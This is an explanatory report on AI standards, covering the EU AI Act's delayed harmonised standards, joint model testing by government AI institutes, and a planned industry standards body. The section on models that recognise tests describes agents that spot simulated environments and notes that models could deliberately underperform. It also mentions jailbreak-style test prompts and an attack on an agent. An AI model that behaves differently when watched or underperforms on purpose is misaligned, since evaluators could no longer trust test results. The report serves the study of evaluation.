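Phone makers share technical standards without any political agreement between the United States and China. In the European Union, by contrast, governments and Parliament agreed on a binding AI law in 2024, but the standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready in time. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the law's main rules, partly for that reason.

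### What a harmonised standard gives a company

The AI Act sets detailed duties for companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI for robot-assisted surgery. The Act states many of these duties in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't give a number or a way to measure it.

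The EU has regulated many products like this since 1985. Lawmakers write the essential requirements, and private standards bodies work out the technical details. The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations for standards on particular parts of a law.
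2. Experts write a draft, outsiders can comment on it in a public enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote.
3. The Commission checks the result against the law and its own request.
4. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Following a standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity" only after the standard is cited. Authorities then treat the company as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers.

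Suppose a small company sells software that sorts job applications. If there is a cited standard on accuracy, the company can run the tests in it and keep the results. If there isn't, it has to choose its own tests and may not learn that they were inadequate until an authority objects. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so companies may choose their own tests even when a standard exists, but this is usually riskier. They therefore have a much stronger reason to adopt a harmonised standard than ISO/IEC 42001, which mostly offers them a certificate to show customers.

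### Two missed deadlines

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request and moves the deadline to August |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the new deadline |
| July 2026 | The EU postpones the high-risk rules |
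| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |

The first deadline gave the two organisations only 23 months, while the average European standard takes about six years. They had to start from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing, and had the final text for only the last nine months. The second deadline added just a few months.

The rules for stand-alone AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed them, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days before that date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery, now start a year later than planned, on 2 August 2028.

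According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), compliance had been more burdensome than expected because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and the conformity assessment system that the Act requires.

The missing standards gave EU lawmakers a good reason to postpone the high-risk rules, but postponing them was still a political choice. The EU could have let the rules start and left companies to prove compliance in their own way, as it did with general-purpose AI models, whose developers have had legal duties since August 2025 without any harmonised standard. Lawmakers were also under pressure to simplify rules for the sake of competitiveness. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU only gave itself more time.

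CEN and CENELEC published the first standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It sets requirements for AI providers' quality management systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

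### Why the work took so long

CEN and CENELEC, much like ISO and IEC, work by consensus, which can take a long time. The draft then goes to a public enquiry and a national vote, and comments at either stage can lead to more rewriting.

The work also requires people who understand both AI and European product law, and there are probably few of them. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, has asked for tax incentives for companies that take part in standards work, to attract more experts. Difficulties for the consumer, environmental and trade union groups that take part include the length and cost of the process and a lack of people with the right skills.

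The Commission considered adopting an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's rules on quality management, which would have been quicker than waiting for a new one. It rejected the standard because it found fundamental differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses largely in relation to its own objectives. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is mainly concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects disabled applicants might be a small risk to a company that expects no lawsuits, but it would be a serious risk under the Act.

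Because the Commission rejected the ISO text, companies that had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 now have a second standard to deal with, although BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) maps the Act's obligations to their existing system. BSI, the British standards body, publishes the European standard even though Britain has left the EU. The Commission may well have been right, since a company could meet the ISO text without protecting the people the Act is meant to protect.

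In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the drafts' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

The officials' checklist may also explain some of the difficulty. Under it, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how anyone could write a precise test for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without interpreting the word "appropriate".

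### Value judgements in an engineering committee

Some of the missing details are not really technical. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. The bank tests the system on 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, and people in group B default more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters the system flags | 80 | 160 |
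| Reliable borrowers it flags by mistake | 20 | 40 |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged by mistake | 2.2% | 5% |

The system looks fair by two measures. It catches the same share of defaulters in each group, and its flags are correct equally often. But a reliable borrower in group B is more than twice as likely to be wrongly denied a loan.

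Better engineering cannot fully remove this conflict unless the system stops making mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would default, $t$ the share of defaulters the system flags, and $v$ the share of its flags that are correct. The share of reliable borrowers it flags by mistake is then

$$f = t \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $t$ and $v$ are the same for both groups but $p$ differs, $f$ must differ too. To make $f$ equal, the bank would have to give up equality in $t$ or $v$. An engineer can calculate all three numbers but has no special authority to decide which should be equal or how large a gap is acceptable.

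ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, wants standards to remain a technical tool that follows political decisions, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. It therefore asks the Commission to write clearer requests. In the loan example, lawmakers or the Commission would choose the measure of fairness, and the committee would specify how to calculate it.

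A committee can avoid the question by standardising the measurements and letting each company set its own limits. That would make consensus easier, but companies would lose some of the certainty they wanted, and the public might get little protection. This is also a problem for the idea that experts can settle AI safety standards while politicians disagree. EU politicians had agreed, but partly by using words such as "appropriate" that left the hardest choices to someone else.

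### Who writes the standards

A committee called JTC 21 writes the AI standards. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee and that the public could not find out whom its experts worked for. The group argues that people who write harmonised standards should work as openly as other lawmakers, partly because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that these standards form part of EU law.

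The campaigners had already told the Commission that the committee did not publish minutes or a list of participants. The European Commission replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standards organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. But under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent.

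The Commission does not know who employs the experts. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each one. In a 2025 questionnaire, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This counts against the claim that industry dominates, but the results are on a password-protected platform, and an independent consultant may have industry clients.

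Some better evidence that smaller interests have influence is that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286, and a trade union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. The Commission also objects that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and much of the expertise with them. This is a fair reason to include those companies, but it doesn't justify keeping their names secret.

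In April 2026 Ombudsman Anjinho (2026) arranged to question officials on whether the Commission could legally require more transparency from the standards bodies. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. But she urged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

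The dispute over the NSA's ciphers shows why this matters for standards that people need to trust. Delegates in that dispute at least knew which agency had designed the ciphers and could demand an explanation from it.

### A proposal to cut six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standard-setting. It estimates that the changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would:

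- set clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests
- let companies use interim documents to help show compliance while experts finish the full standard
- allow more use of specifications from outside the European system, and let other organisations help with urgent or specialised work
- clarify when the Commission can fall back on "common specifications", which it writes itself.

The proposal would also require standards bodies to be more transparent and to involve small firms, civil society and academics more effectively. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) adds that the Commission wants a new expert centre to steer the work. Parliament and the member states still have to approve these plans.

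Some of these aims could conflict, because involving more people usually takes more time. ANEC insists that speeding up the process must not make it less inclusive or transparent. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. Orgalim opposes penalties for delays at the drafting stage, but without them a clearer deadline might be as easy to miss as the last two.

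The AI Act already allows the Commission to write common specifications, which would be a way round a deadlocked standards committee. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to write any for AI, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Kommerskollegium, the Swedish trade agency, warns in *Common Specifications* that extending their use to more laws before the wider reform could cause fragmentation and uncertainty.

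The reform will probably come too late to make much difference to the current AI standards. Four years from the original request would be May 2027, seven months before the first postponed rules start. Six years would be May 2029, after both new start dates.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The standards in the Commission's request cover high-risk systems, not frontier developers' general-purpose models. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard for those models. It points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead.

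Independent experts drafted the Code in about ten months and finished it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise to assess four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They also promise to report their assessments and any serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

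The first signatories, in the summer of 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and find their own way to show that they do.

Signing the Code is therefore attractive mainly because the law backs it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. A developer that follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies, and probably faces fewer questions than one that devises its own.

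The Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but the Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The Code is also not a common testing protocol. Signatories must define their own levels of risk and explain which they consider acceptable, so two developers could both follow the Code and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

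### Is the procedure merely slow?

The delay may reflect slow European standard-setting rather than disagreement among experts about AI. Slowness is not unique to AI. KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* reports that the Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten", its list of the ten worst barriers in the single market. EN 18286 was quick by the usual measure, since CEN and CENELEC published it a little over three years after the request. The Code also supports this view, because a different procedure produced a detailed text on harder technical questions in less than a year.

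This reply explains the missed deadlines quite well, because almost no European committee could have met them, but it is less convincing about the standards that are still missing. The Code could be finished quickly partly because it left each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. EN 18286 covers how a company manages its work, which is easier to agree on than how accurate or fair a system must be. The Commission also objected to the content of the drafts in 2025, which more time alone would not have fixed.

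Only one standard is finished, so it is too early to say how much of the delay was due to disagreement. The later standards should make this clearer. If those on accuracy and bias contain definite limits, or at least a definite method for setting them, then the committee mainly needed more time. If they leave the limits to each company, the committee will have produced standards without settling the question that lawmakers left to it.

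Slowness alone may make the procedure unsuitable for frontier models. Four years before December 2026, OpenAI had only just released ChatGPT. A committee that started work then on a safety test for language models, and met the Commission's new target, would be publishing the test now.

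## Joint testing of AI models by government institutes

Government testers have moved faster than the European standards committees, partly because no legal requirements yet depend on what they agree. American, British and Singaporean institutes finished a first joint test of an AI model in November 2024, before their international network first met. The network published two larger exercises over the next eight months. The first test showed that competent testers can get clearly different scores from the same model on the same questions, and all three exercises help explain why.

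### Ten members, without China

The U.S. Department of Commerce and the State Department launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a government institute or office that works on AI. No treaty binds them, and China is not a member.

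*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief published before the network's launch, compared possible groups of countries. It argued that like-minded governments could act quickly and had plenty of expertise, but that their standards would have little legitimacy elsewhere. Such a group would suit questions that depend on how much risk a society accepts, such as safety thresholds, while a group that included both the United States and China would be better suited to matters such as incident response plans. The network is a like-minded group, but it has not set any safety thresholds.

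In December 2025 the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted a meeting where the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating "U.S. interests" and "gold-standard measurement science" in the network.

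The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice. They plan to work on AI agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). (An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.) But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no published exercise by the whole network after July 2025. South Korea and Singapore have since run their own joint exercise testing whether agents leak sensitive data, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

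### Three exercises

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each of two strands |
| **Tasks** | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages, hacking | Data leaks and fraud in nine languages, hacking |
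| **Who ran models** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore and Britain, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, Britain, Australia and the EU, with variations by France and South Korea |

The first exercise gives the clearest comparison between institutes. These are the scores in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*:

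| Institute | School maths | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight. At first, Singapore still recorded almost three times as many wrong answers as the United States (10.1% against 3.6%). The teams then compared their code and logs and found that they had extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and had set different limits on the text's length. Once they had fixed this, all three scores were within two points of each other.

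The gap of more than nine points in reading comprehension came instead from differences in the instructions given to the model, and nobody had made a mistake. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones.

The second exercise reveals less about differences between institutes, because Singapore ran the main language tests for everyone. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Responses in other languages were usually slightly less safe than those in English. The International Network of AI Safety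 Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the institutes agreed on prompts for the hacking tests beforehand, which made the review faster.

The third exercise covered agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks per language that tested whether agents would leak data or commit fraud. One model behaved safely in about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other in about 23%. In the hacking strand, the institutes changed one setting at a time to measure its effect on the results. The United States did not take part.

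### Why the scores differ

Changing the prompts had little effect in the third exercise, unlike in the first. Removing one of the agents' tools also had little effect, because the agents found workarounds, such as running system commands from inside a Python program. But on one set of tasks, one model used about 13 times as much text without the Python tool, and the other used about 120 times as much. A laboratory with a tighter limit on text would probably have recorded more failures.

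The number of attempts mattered more. On Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks, each model solved about half of the tasks on some but not all of its ten attempts, so its score would be much higher if one success were enough to count a task as solved.

Sampling settings control how randomly a model chooses its next word. When Seah and colleagues raised the main setting, temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. The other model's score changed much less, perhaps because its remaining settings already limited the randomness.

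Errors in the tests caused some failures. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, although the agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways.

Scoring is probably the hardest part to standardise. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model as a judge. In the second exercise, Japan's institute compared the two methods on 400 Japanese responses from each model:

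| | Unacceptable, by human count | Unacceptable, by automated count |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 81 (20%) | 41 (10%) |
| Second model | 30 (8%) | 11 (3%) |

The automated judge never flagged a response that the humans accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. If a standard had allowed at most 15% unacceptable responses, the first model would have passed with automated scoring and failed with human scoring. Across languages, the judge's most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning but then gave the harmful information. In the third exercise, two automated judges disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

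Human reviewers also disagree. A French reviewer and an English reviewer judged similar answers about disabling copyright protection differently because only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Canadian reviewers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poetry was no longer a fair test in Canada because his copyright had expired there.

### One model, two verdicts

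Suppose two laboratories test a model on 100 hacking tasks, and a standard bars the model's release if it solves 50 or more. The model always solves 35 of the tasks, solves another 20 on half of its attempts, and never solves the other 45. Laboratory 1 allows one attempt per task and has accidentally left a necessary file out of four of the 35 tasks the model can always solve. Laboratory 2 includes all the files, allows three attempts per task, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds.

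| | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 31 | 35 |
| Harder tasks solved, on average | $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ | $20 \times (1 - 0.5^3) = 17.5$ |
| Total | 41 | 52.5 |
| Verdict | Release | Hold back |

The missing files are a mistake that the laboratories could find by comparing logs. Fixing it raises the first total to 45, which is still below the limit. The rest of the gap comes from the laboratories' choice of what to measure. Laboratory 1 measures how often the model succeeds, which matters to a customer who wants reliable work. Laboratory 2 measures whether a persistent user will eventually succeed, which is more relevant to hacking because a criminal can usually try again. The laboratories can settle this difference only by agreeing on what the limit is supposed to prevent.

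Two laboratories with identical procedures can also reach opposite verdicts by chance, and will do so about half the time if a model's expected score is right at the limit. A standard therefore needs enough tasks and attempts to keep the uncertainty small, and a rule for results close to the limit.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), the guidance from Seoul, recommends that testers record their sampling settings, the number of attempts, the company that hosts the model and whether its safeguards were on. It recommends scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts to differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. The guidance does not cover agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, and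 it lets testers choose most settings. Both laboratories in the example could follow it and still reach opposite conclusions, but an outsider could see why.

### Why the institutes cooperate, and what they cannot see

The institutes don't need penalties to keep working together, because an institute mainly hurts itself if its results can't be compared with the others'. The stakes have also been low. No model's release depended on the results, and most of the models were openly published, so the institutes could test them without the developer's permission. Seismologists similarly practiced on earthquakes before there was a nuclear test ban treaty.

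Developers decide who gets access to their most capable models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with two of the network's ten members. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute received versions of models with some guardrails removed and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. This is OpenAI's own account, but it suggests that testers with deep access find problems that a public test would miss. However, this testing gives the other eight members nothing to compare.

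Control within the network is also uneven. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the researchers found no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan reviewers who could best spot the errors in Kiswahili had little say over the scoring tools. Countries may be less willing to accept a common test if they supply questions for it but cannot run it or check the scoring themselves.

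### Common yardsticks without a network

Shared software is the easiest route to common testing standards. The British institute's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free tools for running tests and logging the results. A Chinese laboratory can use them without any agreement between governments. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, but the other institutes used the American institute's public code for some of the hacking tasks. Testers must still decide how many attempts to allow, but shared software makes it easy to copy a set of choices.

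Rival developers can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. In one of OpenAI's tests for invented facts, Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer and made more errors. Which behaviour is better depends on how the test scores refusals. Competitors have the skill and the motive to find each other's faults, but either can withdraw at any time, and each may favour tests on which its own models do well. The companies' plan with Google to certify outside auditors would reduce the risk of such bias.

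An outsider can avoid most of this bargaining by testing every model the same way, without asking developers to agree to a standard. AfroBench, from the African research community Masakhane, covers 64 African languages. But Adan and colleagues point out that it ran on time-limited credits from two providers. They also note that neither AfroBench nor the four other African benchmarking projects they studied documents access to models before release. Results from this kind of outside testing usually come too late to delay or prevent a model's release.

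An outside tester's ranking of models is more reliable when the gaps between them are large. If one model cheats on 1% of its tasks and another on 60%, differences in settings are unlikely to explain the gap. But when models are only a few points apart, another tester's scenarios might reverse their order.

### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. The third exercise gave some reason to doubt this. When Seah and colleagues asked an agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number, it did so, but called the task an "exercise" and advised using such simulations responsibly. They counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to detect that its surroundings were simulated, often because the tools were unrealistic.

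This can make an apparent improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a new model attacks an outside system in 5% of test runs, compared with 20% for its predecessor, but more often writes that it is being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether the new model is safer or just better at detecting tests. The testers could tell the model that the target is real, but it might still treat the run as a test.

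The network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers cannot solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions one. Nobody yet has a good way to measure this unspoken recognition. It matters most for tests of how a model chooses to behave. Tests of what a model can do are more robust, although a model could deliberately do badly on them. The network has started with the easier part of the problem, since its guidance mostly covers tests of capability.

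A common test could be easier for models to recognize, because wider use makes it more likely to end up in their training data. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk, but fewer outsiders can then check their quality. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the procedure, the scoring rules and some sample tasks, and to keep replacing the private ones.

### Measurement first or standards first?

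Some people think measurement science has to mature before anyone writes standards, and the network's new name fits that view. A good argument for it is that a legal limit would be arbitrary if a better prompt could change the score by nine points. The limit could also become outdated, since standards bodies typically revise a standard only every five years.

Others would start with rough standards and improve them through use. The exercises give this view some support. The institutes did not know that they were extracting maths answers differently until they tried to run the same test. They then agreed on hacking prompts before the next exercise, which went more smoothly. In 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, had already listed shared testing practices as urgent and ready for standardisation, but it thought methods for explaining how models work needed more research. Rules can also create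 demand for better measurement. The EU's Code of Practice requires the developers that follow its safety chapter to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, which gives them a reason to learn how to do so.

The case for starting early is stronger for procedures than for limits, because testers can compare and correct the results of a flawed procedure, while a flawed limit may block a safe model or let through a dangerous one. But the network's exercises had nothing at stake, so they cannot show how well its procedures would work when a developer wants to pass. A provisional limit with an expiry date would be one way to find out. Waiting for settled science could take a very long time. The network needed 20 months to agree its first guidance, which leaves out agents even though the network had published tests of them a year earlier.

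## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The government institutes have tested models together, but no release has depended on the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write common standards for testing models before release without government oversight. In early December 2026 it was still only a plan. Much of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to the news site The Information, so these details may change.

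### How the government dropped out

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI lab Google DeepMind. His essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, called for an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). AI developers would pay for the body, but its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would decide which models count as "frontier" and test them. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but testing could become mandatory for any model offered in the United States once the tests had proved effective.

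Reports differ on when developers would have to hand over a model. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, says at least 30 days before release, but Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), says up to 30 days. Under the Axios version, a developer could in principle submit a model the day before release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a stricter body. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, and he wanted an AI equivalent that could block releases from its first day. But Hassabis's version had wider appeal. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

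The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have supervised the AI body too. Stan reports that officials drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. The order stalled after public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to Li (李) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

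The companies did not initially want a body free of government. On 9 September, Lehane wrote for OpenAI that it would work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September.

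The missing political support here is domestic. No treaty was under discussion, and the companies' own government could not agree on whether to supervise them. But it did ask for standards first, as people hoping for technical agreement without political agreement would want.

### What the authority would do

The plan gives the authority four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before developers release a model
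- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' existing voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for independent auditors and certifying them.

If the standards body turned developers' promises into specific practices, outsiders could tell whether developers had kept those promises. In the Paris Declaration, for example, developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate". A standard could specify how many days the evaluators get, whether they can test a version without safeguards, and what they may publish without the developer's permission.

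The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They would add further tests to CAISI's. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

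The leadership is also open. Li lists several candidates for the senior posts:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

The companies have approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to JRJ (金融界), in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Nobody had formally approached some of the people under consideration. A chief executive who had worked in a Republican or Democratic White House might help the authority win government backing later, but would do little to reassure people who worry about its independence from the companies.

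Membership may be the most contentious question. The authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Its planners do not expect to include Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, but could bring those developers in later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how the authority could make developers submit to its tests if they have not joined.

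### Where FINRA gets its powers

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. It writes rules for stockbrokers, licenses them and watches the markets for manipulation. It depends heavily on federal law, although it looks like self-regulation.

Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929, and amended it in 1938 to let associations of brokers police their members under the SEC's supervision. In 2007 the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled firm loses the right to do most of its business.

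The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules and can change the rules itself. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC can also punish FINRA for failing to enforce the law against its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm called Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably could not exercise that much power without government review.

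| | FINRA | The planned AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | The law requires it | Terms undecided, but no law requires it |
| **Rules** | The SEC approves most of them | No government approval |
| **Penalties** | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| **Cost of expulsion** | The firm loses most of its business | Damage to reputation, perhaps lost customers |
| **Supervisor** | The SEC | None |
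| **Board** | Public members outnumber industry members | Undecided |

The AI authority would therefore lack the main things that make brokers obey FINRA. It could still write fines into a contract with its members, but they would have to be very large. If a developer gained $400 million by releasing a model a month before it had passed its tests, and the authority had a 50% chance of finding out, the fine would have to be more than $800 million to make cheating unprofitable. In 2021, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, FINRA's largest penalty until then. A developer facing an $800 million fine from a private body might also leave the authority, whereas a broker cannot leave FINRA without giving up its business.

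FINRA's record suggests that even strong legal powers don't guarantee strict enforcement. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that advises law firms in securities cases, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

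Other federal agencies besides the SEC have explicit legal authority to supervise self-regulatory organisations, although Kahn writes that the SEC is the only one. One of them oversees reliability standards for the electricity grid, which are a better precedent for AI than FINRA is. American power companies founded a council in 1968, after a huge blackout, to write voluntary standards for the grid. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress provided for mandatory standards and penalties under a federal energy regulator. The council's successor, NERC, still writes the standards.

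This is close to Hassabis's proposal for AI, a voluntary industry body that later gets legal force. The engineers' earlier work gave Congress something to build on, but Congress acted only after 37 years and a second disaster. An executive order could not have provided the same powers.

### Other industry bodies

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members compare safety practices and publish technical reports, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The Forum doesn't certify models or punish members. Li describes the planned authority as an attempt to create a body with more power to act.

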